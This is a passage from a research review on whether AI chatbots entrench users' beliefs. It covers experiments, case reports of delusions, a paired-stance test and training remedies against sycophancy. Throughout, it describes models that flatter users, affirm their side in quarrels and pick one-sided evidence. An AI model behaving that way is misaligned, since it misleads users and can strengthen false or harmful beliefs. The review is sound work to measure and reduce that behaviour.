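On the other hand, the assistant can't have been repeating one fixed answer to everybody, because its arguments depended heavily on which way the user leaned. I think the evidence probably reflects a mixture of two effects: users hear counterarguments they had overlooked, and they are pulled towards the assistant's answer. A further experiment could measure these separately. Researchers would ask the assistant to recommend a choice without telling it which way anyone leans. They would then look for tasks in which people who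 lean towards a high number still choose less than the recommendation when they don't chat. In those tasks, hearing overlooked counterarguments should lower these people's choices, while a pull towards the assistant's answer should raise them. To test for understanding, researchers could give participants a similar problem afterwards without the assistant.

On either explanation, the ordinary assistant did not entrench its users' choices on average. But what a developer should do next depends on which explanation is right. If the assistant draws everyone to its own answer, it has a persuasion problem, and training it to oppose users' leanings could make that worse.

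### From short tasks to cherished beliefs

Participants had formed their leanings in these tasks, such as how many tables of digits to count at 25 cents each, only a minute or two earlier, so a chatbot could easily mention something they hadn't considered. Someone who has argued about abortion or gun control for twenty years has heard most of the counterarguments and has answers ready. Part of the effect may also come from the chatbot explaining the task. The gap narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations when participants had got a comprehension question wrong and by 0.19 when they hadn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

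Money also changes what people want from an assistant. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect what participants or others received, so participants had a reason to want good advice. They could also earn a bonus for conversations that were engaged and on topic. The parent isn't paid for being right about school start times, and if her friends are all campaigning for the change, giving up her view could hurt her standing with them.

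Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and other tasks, but the comparison is imprecise. The estimated narrowing was 0.07 standard deviations in moral tasks (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.16 in the others. They accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. A single three-minute chat also can't reproduce weeks of conversation in which a user hears about a subject mainly from one assistant.

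There is some evidence that the result isn't limited to people who are new to chatbots. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leanings by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less. An unmodified model doesn't necessarily entrench users on political topics either. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study by Rathje and colleagues that covered four political topics and had one group use an unprompted chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the study as finding no effect of standard models, although chatbots told to be sycophantic did make attitudes more extreme.

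### When the baseline is zero or negative

A developer who finds no entrenchment should first check whether the study could have detected any. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the Puppet conversations, a trial with 250 people in each group estimates the baseline to within about 4 points. An estimate of zero would be compatible with 3 points of entrenchment. The developer needs to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, and can call the baseline negligible only if the whole confidence interval lies below that size.

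The average effect can be zero even when some users are affected, such as those who started out wrong. But testing many subgroups will eventually produce a positive result, as the coffee task shows. A developer who wants to base a project on such a result should repeat it with new participants before training anything.

If the baseline really is close to zero, one option is to look for a setting where it isn't. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, but more when users stated a belief or conviction. A trial in which people ask the assistant neutral questions may therefore miss an effect that appears when they state their opinions. The effect may also appear in longer conversations, on political subjects, or when the assistant has a stored user profile. The new setting has to be one that real users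 encounter, and the developer has to repeat the comparison between the unmodified model and no chat in that setting. A positive baseline in conversations about religion would justify a claim about those conversations, but not about chatbots in general.

Studying an amplified model is also a reasonable way to learn which features of a reply strengthen beliefs, because a larger effect takes fewer participants to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann compared conversations and found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and that flattery predicted them least. Their results for choices also show that amplification doesn't guarantee an effect, so the amplified model needs its own comparison with no chat. A report of such a study should state in its title or summary that the model was amplified.

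The developer can also conclude that there is no entrenchment to reduce. Making the assistant less sycophantic may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving users more accurate answers, but the developer should then measure accuracy and make a claim about that. If the baseline is negative, it may be more useful to check whether the assistant is also weakening beliefs that users are right to hold strongly.

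### Why success against an amplified model is not enough

Suppose the average signed shift, compared with no chat, is −3 points with the unmodified model and +5 with an amplified one. A developer trains the amplified model until its shift falls to +1 and announces a reduction of 4 points. That figure is correct, but ordinary users talk to the unmodified model, where the average shift was already −3.

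The effect of the same training on ordinary users depends on what the model learned. An amplified model usually behaves as it does because of an instruction, like the sentence about helping people feel confident. Training might teach the model only to disregard that sentence, which would remove the amplification but change nothing for ordinary users, whose assistant never received the instruction. Or the model might learn to add an objection to every reply. Ordinary users could then go from −3 to −7, and some of the beliefs they became less sure of would be correct.

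Amplified models may also behave differently from any model on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all were less sycophantic than the amplified chatbots. The same amplifying sentence also had different effects on the two models in the experiment. Amplified GPT-5.2 did not significantly change the gap between the two sides' choices, while amplified GPT-4o still narrowed it by about 0.1 standard deviations. A remedy that works on one amplified model might therefore fail on another, or on an ordinary assistant.

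To support a claim about ordinary users, the developer has to apply the training to the unmodified model, leave out the amplifying instruction, and compare the result with both the unmodified model and no chat. If the unmodified model did not entrench users compared with no chat, this comparison can show at most that the training did no harm.

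## Settings in which entrenchment has been found

An ordinary assistant didn't entrench people's beliefs in Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty tasks, so researchers have to study the effect in other settings. In experiments with a guessing game, political arguments and personal quarrels, people were more confident after talking to some chatbots than to others. Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions seemed to grow in conversation with a chatbot. But none of this work found that an unmodified model strengthened beliefs compared with no chat. Most of it compared one chatbot with another, so interpreting the results depends heavily on how the second chatbot behaved.

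### Guessing a rule

The best evidence that an unmodified model entrenches beliefs comes from the guessing game that Batista and Griffiths used to test their theory. They recruited 557 people online to play three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, players saw three numbers, guessed the rule behind them (it was "all even"), and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 in the first round, so the chatbot supplied only two sequences per player.

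The game had five versions of the chatbot. Four of them produced these results:

| Version | How it chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Confirming | To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
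| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Players who talked to the default model became slightly surer of guesses that were nearly always wrong. The 62-point difference between the default and random groups overstates entrenchment, because nearly all of it comes from the random group, whose members justifiably lost confidence after seeing sequences that contradicted their narrow guesses. The experiment had no group that saw no new sequences, but such players would probably have stayed about as confident as they were, and compared with them the default model's effect might be around 5 points.

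The change in confidence also isn't quite a signed shift, because players rated whatever guess they held at the time. Someone who replaced "increases by two" with "any even numbers" rated a different claim in the last round than in the first. Asking players to rate their first guess again at the end would solve this.

Players also dropped out of the random group more often, with 16.1 per cent never giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. This can't explain the random group's fall in confidence. Even if every missing player had gained 100 points, the largest rise possible, the group's average would still have fallen by about 32 points. The default model's small effect is more sensitive to dropout. If 5 per cent of its players had left after losing 60 points each, the true average rise would be about 2 points instead of 5.4.

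Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model inflated confidence about as much as the confirming version. Their test counted the two effects as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.3 points. That margin is twice the default model's effect, so a chatbot that left confidence unchanged might also have passed.

It is also unclear whether the default model was being sycophantic. Many people would continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 without hearing anyone's guess, and GPT-5.1 may do the same. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes besides training on human preferences. For example, the model may treat a request for help as a request for verification, or favour whatever is most consistent with the text so far.

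Results from the fifth version are weak evidence against sycophancy as the explanation. The researchers told this version to validate players enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions about sequences. Its players found the rule 11.8 per cent of the time, twice as often as the default model's players. If sycophancy had caused the default model's low rate, players using a more sycophantic version should have done at least as badly. However, the difference amounts to about six people and could easily be due to chance.

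A simple experiment could settle the question by hiding the player's guess from the model. If the model still offers 8-10-12, it isn't responding to the guess, so training it to agree less would not help. The model would instead need to learn to pick more informative examples. The player's belief counts as entrenched either way, because the definition doesn't require sycophancy.

The game is convenient to study first because the median player finished in 5.4 minutes, every guess can be checked against a known answer, and a researcher could easily add a group that sees no new sequences. But players aren't attached to a guess they made a minute ago, and a wrong guess has no consequences.

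### Political opinions

In experiments on political opinions, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of chatbot.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans each had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, a second with a chatbot told to validate their views, and a third with a chatbot told to question them. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they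 were, before and after the conversation.

The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, but no group used an uninstructed chatbot, so the evidence about ordinary assistants comes only from the first two experiments.

| Chatbot's instructions | Effect on political attitudes |
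|---|---|
| None | No effect found |
| Validate the user's views | More extreme and more certain |
| Question the user's views | Less extreme and less certain |

These experiments are good evidence that an amplified model can entrench political opinions, but they neither support nor rule out the claim that an unmodified one does. If the four groups in the first experiment were equal in size, each had about 270 people. Comparing the final ratings of two groups that size would often miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. Adjusting for the earlier ratings makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a small effect. Also, the comparison group had an unrelated chat rather than no chat.

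The third experiment helps explain why the amplified model strengthened opinions. The validating and questioning chatbots each had two versions, one that supplied facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the theory that people treat selected evidence as a fair sample, and it agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Researchers looking for entrenchment in political conversations should therefore pay more attention to which facts a chatbot leaves out than to how warmly it speaks.

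Disagreement may entrench some people as well. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them with arguments framed in the values of a political stance. The chatbots changed attitudes significantly overall, and people with moderate views seemed the most open to persuasion. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that people with more extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them.

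This finding is exploratory and based on what people wrote, and someone who defends a view strongly in a chat may still doubt it more afterwards. It is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that questioning chatbots reduced certainty on average, because a minority of users could still have become more certain. Anyone who tries to reduce entrenchment by making a model argue back should check how this affects users who start near the ends of the scale.

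### Quarrels with other people

People also ask chatbots about personal conflicts, such as whether they were right to leave a sibling off a guest list or tell a friend's secret. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on such conflicts.

In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute from Reddit, where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the average rating from participants who received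 sycophantic replies minus the average from the other group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

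The tone of the reply and its supposed author made no significant difference to either outcome. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those written after a non-sycophantic reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent of those written after a sycophantic one.

These are large effects for such short conversations, but they don't establish entrenchment. In the first two experiments, participants judged a stranger's behaviour from the stranger's point of view, so they had no existing belief to strengthen. The third experiment involved people's own beliefs, but it compared the sycophantic model with one that took the opposite side. The instructions printed in the paper's preprint told the second model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

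Participants in the live chat gave these ratings only after the conversation, so we can't tell which group's ratings the conversation changed. The paper describes the difference of 1.04 as an increase of 25 per cent, which implies averages of about 4.2 and 5.2. People who hadn't talked to any chatbot might have rated themselves at either figure, or somewhere in between.

We also don't know which group's ratings were closer to what the evidence warranted. For the live chat, the researchers chose kinds of conflict in which reasonable arguments could support either person. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving model told them they hadn't.

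The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to build. A control group whose members rated their own conduct twice, with no chat in between, would avoid this difficulty.

One check suggests that the result is relevant to ordinary assistants. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5, without the special instructions, write the next reply at each turn of the live-chat conversations. Both endorsed the user's actions about as often as the sycophantic model did. By contrast, no ordinary model matched Conlon and Schwardmann's amplified model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have matched the sycophantic model partly because they were continuing conversations in which another model had already taken a side.

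Both models in the live chat had instructions not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. Unlike the sycophantic model, an ordinary assistant might tell someone they did nothing wrong and then offer to help them write a conciliatory message, and this difference could affect willingness to repair.

People may have felt more in the right because the sycophantic model's replies rarely suggested considering the other person's point of view. Fewer than 10 per cent did so, compared with a much larger share of the disapproving model's replies.

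### What the 49 per cent figure means

The same paper reports that models affirm users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do. The underlying data show that this gap is in percentage points, and that the relative difference is much larger. Scientific American wrongly takes the figure to mean that a chatbot is 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view.

For general questions about personal advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39.1 per cent of the time, according to the preprint. The rates it lists for the 11 models average about 87 per cent. That is 48 percentage points higher, or more than twice as often. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models at only 58 per cent. The headline number seems to be the average of three results:

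- 48 points above human replies for the advice questions
- 51 per cent endorsement for the Reddit posts, which the researchers had selected because the community's verdict went against the writer
- 47 per cent endorsement for statements about harmful actions, for which the paper gives no human rate

These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. Most replies to the advice questions did neither. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of all its replies and GPT-4o in 19 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for people. By this measure models still approve more often than people do, except for two of the smaller models, which approve about as often. The share of all replies is the better predictor of how often a real user will receive approval.

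### Delusions after long use

In the most severe reported cases, people who talked to a chatbot for days or weeks came to believe things that were plainly false. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, review media reports of delusions, suicide and attempted homicide linked to chatbots. Two of them work in UK mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

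A case report can show that something is possible and, if a transcript survives, what the chatbot wrote and in what order the beliefs appeared. For example, a patient might mention a vague suspicion, receive a reply that treats it as reasonable, and return the next day with a more elaborate version. Such a record is useful to researchers because an experiment lasting a few minutes could not reveal this progression.

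A case report can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and Dohnány and colleagues state that it is difficult to infer cause from such anecdotes. The illness could have come first. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep little and want to talk for hours, and a chatbot is always available. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more likely to be isolated, which makes long conversations with a chatbot more likely. A person who was already becoming delusional might have built the same delusion around a television programme.

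ChatGPT has so many users that journalists could find many striking cases of users with delusions even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 900 million users, that would be 90,000 people a year, many of whom would have talked to ChatGPT about their new beliefs. Journalists are also unlikely to write about someone whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion.

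A chatbot could also strengthen a delusion it did not start. This would be entrenchment, and possibly very harmful, but clinicians can rarely distinguish it from the ordinary course of the illness using one patient's history. The evidence that the chatbot contributed is stronger if the belief weakens when the patient stops using it and returns when they start again. Even then, patients often stop when they enter hospital or begin medication, so the improvement may have another cause.

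Dohnány and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. The researchers gave the users different levels of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that paranoia can escalate between two language models, but the researchers chose the chatbot's personas, and simulated users often change their minds differently from people.

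Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, but they could have a developer randomly give some of its heaviest users a version that affirms less. If clear signs of delusional thinking then became rarer in that group's conversations, the ordinary version would be at least partly responsible for such thinking. The study would need a very large number of users, because the outcome is rare, and a way to detect delusions that doesn't depend on how the chatbot replies.

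### Comparing the settings

| Setting | Chatbot | Compared with | Change in users' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a rule | Unmodified | Random examples | Slightly surer of mostly wrong guesses, while the comparison group became much less sure |
| Political opinions | Unmodified | Chat about pets | No effect found |
| Political opinions | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
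| Political opinions | Told to question | Chat about pets | Less extreme and less certain |
| Own personal conflict | Told to take the user's side | Chatbot told to disapprove | Surer of being in the right, but either chatbot could be responsible |
| Thirty decision tasks | Unmodified | No chat | Choices moved away from the initial leaning |
| Thirty decision tasks | Amplified | No chat | Choices about the same, but surer of the initial leaning |
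| Long, intense use | Various | Nothing | Delusions grew in some reported cases, for unknown reasons |

Several features could explain why conversations strengthen beliefs in some settings and weaken them in others. The following explanations are all hypotheses, because the studies used different models, outcomes and comparison groups, and there are more possible explanations than settings.

The first is how one-sided the evidence is. In the thirty tasks, choices moved away from the user's leaning when 62 per cent of the chatbot's arguments supported it, but hardly at all when 77 per cent did. In the guessing game, the confirming version was instructed to offer only support. Beliefs may strengthen only when counterarguments are rare. If so, a model could be mildly sycophantic without entrenching users' beliefs.

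Another possibility is that entrenchment depends on who has the missing information. An assistant often knows things about tax or investment that the user doesn't, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. It can ask how the other person felt, but it can't report what they would have said. If so, advice about personal conflicts is the most promising place to look for entrenchment by an unmodified model, especially since ordinary models seem to approve so readily in these cases.

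Strong attachment to a belief may not explain entrenchment well. People care far more about abortion than about a number sequence, yet the uninstructed chatbots had no detectable effect on political opinions. Users who are already sure of a belief might ignore flattery as well as counterarguments. Stating a leaning doesn't seem to be enough to cause entrenchment either, because most participants in the thirty tasks did so in their opening message.

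Longer use could increase entrenchment because a user who returns every day hears less from other people. The only evidence for this in people comes from case reports, where the effect of longer use is hard to separate from the effects of illness and isolation.

The idea about missing information would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who had quarrelled and ask each person how right they think they were. Some would then discuss the quarrel with an unmodified assistant that knew only their own account, some with the same assistant after it had read both accounts, and some with no one. If the idea is right, people in the first group should become more confident that they were right than those who didn't chat, and people in the second group should not.

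## Changing the replies by instruction and by training

A developer can change an assistant's replies by giving it a new instruction or by training it. An instruction takes minutes to write, and the developer can withdraw it the same day. Training is therefore worthwhile only if it works better than the best available instruction, not just better than the unmodified model.

### Instructions to disagree

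The obvious instruction to give a chatbot is to argue against the user. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot before discussing it by text with another person. The chatbot always opposed the participant, always supported them, or presented both sides. People who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others did but trusted the chatbot less.

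This isn't enough evidence to recommend an opposing assistant. There were fewer than 30 participants per version, all of them talked to a chatbot, and the other person's arguments could also have changed their opinions. An assistant that opposes everyone will weaken correct opinions too. In Batista and Griffiths' guessing game, players found the rule less often with a chatbot told to contradict their guesses than with random examples.

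Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, separately varied a chatbot's stated party and whether it agreed with the user. Each of 1,983 US adults chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot posed as a Democrat or a Republican, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position. Compared with a chatbot that agreed and claimed the participant's own party, one that agreed but claimed the other party narrowed the gap in participants' warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points. One that disagreed but claimed the participant's own party narrowed it by 3.1 points. Neither difference was still significant at least four weeks later.

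Participants' own positions did not change detectably in any condition relative to the agreeing chatbot from their own party. A researcher who measured only warmth towards opponents could have mistaken an increase in warmth for weaker entrenchment. The lack of a detectable change in positions doesn't show that agreement is harmless, because participants rated how much they agreed with a summary of their own statement, and many probably started near the top of the scale, with little room to become more certain.

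### Instructions to ask questions

A chatbot can also ask users how they know what they claim to know, a style of conversation called *street epistemology*. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested this style on people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 6 to 9 out of 10. The chatbot asked for their reasons and then their reservations, and supplied no facts.

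Belief fell on average, but it also fell among people who reflected on their reasons or reservations without a chatbot, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs by about as much, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Such questions seem to make people less sure of their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right.

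Part of the fall in ratings may be regression to the mean, because the study selected people with high first ratings and compared each group with its own earlier answers. The effect was not significant among people who considered it extremely important that their belief was accurate, or among the most conspiracy-minded. People with the most entrenched beliefs may therefore benefit least from being questioned.

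### Instructions to supply evidence

Giving people facts has better support. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 1,290 people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief at 50 or more out of 100, and then discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that argued against it. For some groups, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation:

- the chatbot informed people instead of trying to persuade them
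- its replies were about half as long
- participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds
- the conversation took the form of a debate
- the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning

Only the last change substantially reduced the effect. The experiment was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could have missed smaller differences between the other versions.

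In the second experiment, 336 people had a full dialogue, 364 read a single message tailored to their belief, and 203 chatted about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. The unrelated chats show how far ratings would have fallen anyway, which the street epistemology study couldn't show. A single message still reduced belief, so a dialogue wasn't essential.

Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts did more than validation to make political attitudes extreme. Both results suggest that a developer should focus on which evidence the assistant provides. But writing the debunking instructions required knowing which side was wrong. A developer can't write such an instruction for every question about schools, and someone could use the same technique to promote falsehoods.

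A general assistant needs an instruction that works when it hasn't been told the correct answer. Yao and colleagues cite research in which rewording users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. An assistant could do this before each reply. If a parent writes "I think later starts help", it could reword the statement as "Do later starts help?" and collect the evidence on that question before answering. This method is a simple baseline against which to compare training.

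### The paired-stance test

To find out whether a reply depends on the user's opinion, a researcher can send the assistant the same question from two users who differ only in what they believe. One parent writes that she suspects later starts help, and another writes that she suspects they don't. The researcher then compares the facts, the arguments and the verdict in the replies. Suppose the replies contain:

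| | Reply to the supporter | Reply to the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that found a benefit | 4 | 2 |
| Studies that found none | 1 | 3 |
| Share of studies favouring later starts | 80% | 40% |
| Verdict | Later starts probably help | The evidence is mixed |

The stance gap is 40 percentage points, even though every study in both replies could be real. For comparison, 62 per cent of the ordinary assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. If that share was the same for users on both sides, reversing a user's leaning would reduce the share of arguments for her original side from 62 to 38 per cent, a gap of 24 points.

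A model's answers vary even when the prompt is identical, so the researcher should generate many replies to each version and use the average gap. A version with no opinion is also useful, because it shows whether the assistant slants its evidence for both parents or only for one. The people or models counting the arguments shouldn't be told which parent received which reply.

Tests with only one version of each question are harder to interpret. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes a test in an older format, in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. An answer that matches the user's beliefs counts as sycophantic. If a model always chose the same position and half the users held that position, the model would have a sycophancy rate of 50 per cent even though the users' beliefs had no influence on its answers. Its stance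 gap in a paired test would be zero.

The paired format has already exposed sycophancy in personal conflicts. Yao and colleagues cite research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases. Some of those users must have had the weaker case.

The test can't show whether a reply is accurate or balanced. An assistant that gave both parents the same four favourable studies and omitted three unfavourable ones would pass. Researchers therefore also need to compare the replies with a fair summary of the evidence.

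### Training on examples where the opinion is irrelevant

The simplest training method uses questions with known answers. The developer adds a user's opinion to each question, chosen at random so that it is equally likely to be right or wrong, and trains the model to give the correct answer. The model can't reduce its errors by agreeing or disagreeing with the user, so it should learn to ignore the opinion. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2024) was an early paper on this approach.

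If the user's opinion is wrong in every training example, the model can learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes 14,222 training pairs, built from 4,998 reference answers, in which every added opinion pointed to an incorrect answer. If the user is also always wrong in the test questions, a model that has learned to contradict users will look like one that has learned to judge for itself. Adding test questions in which the user is right would reveal the difference.

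This method also needs questions whose answers the developer knows, which excludes questions such as whether schools should start later. A reply with the correct verdict may still present a biased selection of evidence.

### Consistency training

Consistency training avoids the need for known answers, because the model's own reply to a neutral question serves as the target. The basic version has three steps:

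1. Ask the original model "Do later starts help?" and record its reply, y.
2. Add an opinion to the question, such as "I think they do."
3. Train the model to give y to the question with the opinion.

Training minimises

loss = −log P(y | question with the opinion)

which is lowest when the model is certain to produce the neutral reply. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared this version with one that matches the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a prompt. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), the two versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Developers don't have to write ideal replies for either, and can generate new targets whenever the model changes.

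*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, using two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training question began with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", and 80 per cent of these hints were wrong. The table shows how much less often Gemma gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong hint.

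| Method | What training matches with and without the hint | Reduction for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The text of the answer | Three quarters or more |
| ACT | Activations | Just over half |
| AttCT | Attention, meaning how much the model draws on each part of the question | Just under half |
| RMCT | How often the model gives the hinted answer | Three quarters or more |

For Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of the effect and BCT removed the least. Every method worked less well on five kinds of hint that weren't in the training data, such as an earlier wrong answer planted in the conversation.

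The position of the hint also mattered. All the training hints came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama follow it more often than before training. If this holds for longer replies, a parent who asks a question and then adds her opinion might get almost the same flattery as before. Developers could train with opinions in several positions, but they would still need to test each position, because Gupta and colleagues found that such training changed where it worked.

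RMCT's result for Gemma is partly misleading because, after training, the model answered D to 54 per cent of questions without a hint. A model that often answers D will look resistant to hints for A, B or C, whether or not the user's opinion influences its answers. Under a stricter count, RMCT removed only 10 per cent of the effect of hints at the end of the prompt.

All four methods also made the models less likely to follow correct hints. The researchers gave each model questions it had got wrong by itself, with either the correct answer or another wrong answer as a hint. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about the same for each. Making BCT's targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly made the training less effective rather than more selective.

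This may or may not be a fault. A bare hint contains no argument, and a model that doesn't know the answer can't know which hints are right. Ignoring right and wrong hints alike could be reasonable if users' guesses are no better than chance. But a correct answer is often easier to recognise than to find, and a model that checked each suggestion would follow the correct ones more often. The training didn't teach the models to do this.

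Consistency training also copies whatever is wrong with the neutral reply. If the assistant leaves out unfavourable studies when nobody has stated an opinion, it will learn to leave them out for everyone. Gupta and colleagues also cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more so. This is a serious risk for developers who work with an amplified model.

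### Correcting preference data and rewards

Developers can also change what training rewards. In the earlier example, raters' slight preference for agreement raised the reward for agreeing answers by 0.12. Subtracting 0.12 from the reward of every agreeing answer would cancel that increase.

However, the same penalty would apply when the model agreed with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validation was often largest in those cases, so a blanket penalty would remove much of the validation that people were right to prefer. It is better to correct only the comparisons in which raters preferred unwarranted agreement, but someone has to judge which agreement was warranted.

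A reward based on the paired-stance test needs fewer such judgements:

reward = quality of the replies − λ × stance gap

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises the gap. With λ = 0.5 and a gap of 40 points (0.40), the penalty is 0.20. The model can agree with the supporter without penalty, as long as it would have given the sceptic the same evidence. It could also avoid the penalty by giving nobody any evidence, so the quality score has to reward informative replies.

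RMCT applies this principle to multiple-choice answers by rewarding the model for choosing the hinted option about as often as it would without the hint. The experiments don't show whether the same kind of reward would improve the model's choice of evidence in a long reply.

Better preferences alone will probably not be enough, because models defer to claims in a prompt even before any preference training.

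### When a user's claim is evidence

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model defers to users in this way largely because it revises its answers in response to any new information in the prompt. On their account, this useful tendency leads to sycophancy about facts when the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight.

Researchers tested four recent models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own. The researchers then added a claim that a wrong answer was correct and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their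 answer usually sided with the source.

An unsupported claim persuaded the models more often when it came from the user than when the same claim came from a neutral third party. Approval-seeking doesn't seem to explain much of this effect, because telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user.

Bayes' rule shows why a model shouldn't always ignore a user's opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a user who is right about 70 per cent of such questions says B. Her opinion has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in favour of B. A model with a credence of 0.95 in A should lower it to 0.89 and keep its answer, but a model with a credence of 0.60 should lower it to 0.39 and switch to B.

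That calculation assumes the user has information that the model lacks. A parent's general opinion about school start times probably adds very little to the published research. But if she reports that results rose at her daughter's school after it moved to a nine o'clock start, that is a new fact, and the reply should take it into account.

Shapira and colleagues found that less sycophantic models also tended to accept fewer suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27 per cent of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 per cent. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that resisting users makes a model less likely to accept good corrections.

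Changing the instructions of a single model gives better evidence, because its knowledge stays the same. The researchers added system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models became less willing to follow credible sources as well as users, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four recent models). An instruction not to flatter can therefore make an assistant worse at accepting corrections. Tests of any remedy should include users who present good evidence, and the remedy should not change how the model responds to them.

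### Changing the model's internals

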